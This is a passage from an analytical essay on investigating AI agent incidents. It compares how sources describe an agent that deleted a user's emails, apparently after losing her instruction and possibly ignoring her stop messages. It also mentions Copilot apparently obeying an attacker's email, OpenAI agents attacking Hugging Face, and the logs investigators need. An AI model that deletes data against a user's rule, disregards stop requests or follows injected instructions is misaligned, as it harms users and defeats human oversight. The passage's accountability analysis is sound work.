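Describing an accident as a broken link does not prevent hindsight bias. The Kegworth pilots had many instruments to monitor, and the vibration indicator stood out only after the crash. According to Stanton and Harvey, before the Hawk study analysts had used broken links only to examine past accidents.

Many analysts of AI agent incidents also depend on second-hand reports, which can change the category they assign. Yue says the agent lost her instruction. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), a database entry with an AI-generated summary, says the agent ignored her rule. An analyst who read only that entry would probably record a violation. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026) presents the loss of the instruction as established fact and misquotes the instruction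 as "Do not delete any emails."

Accounts of the damage also differ. *Uncovering Security Threats* reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while Wang, Zhu and colleagues put the loss at more than 200 emails. The headline on the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page states that the agent "tried to delete" emails. Wang, Zhu and colleagues note that neither of their two databases records how many actions came between the last human input and the harm, whether the agent had to ask for approval, or whether anyone could undo the result.

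Ezell and colleagues say investigators need logs of all the agent's inputs and outputs, documentation of the system and its changes, and details of the tools it used. The table applies this list to the open questions about the two incidents.

| Open question | Records that could answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the summary keep Yue's instruction? | The saved summary and the text the model received afterwards |
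| Did her stop messages reach the model? | Model inputs and actions, with times |
| Did another instruction tell the agent to be proactive? | The agent's standing instructions and memory files |
| Did Copilot mistake the attacker for its user? | The email, the model's written reasoning and its output |
| Would Microsoft's fix stop a similar email? | Documentation of the fix, and access to the system for new tests |

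Yue may have the first three sets of records on her own computer. Microsoft holds most of the evidence on Copilot. Even a company willing to share its logs may have deleted them because they contain private data. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some customers could arrange for it to keep none. They recommend that developers store full logs for an initial period, keep them longer for riskier uses, and let investigators rerun the same version of the system.

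After the Tempe crash, the NTSB could use its legal powers to get evidence from Uber, but investigators of AI agents often depend on goodwill. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI voluntarily gave outside researchers access to information about the incident, according to Newton (2026) in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that Kate Crawford, a researcher at the University of Southern California, is calling for audits that trace an agent's failure from end to end and establish who was responsible, so that a company cannot simply blame the algorithm.
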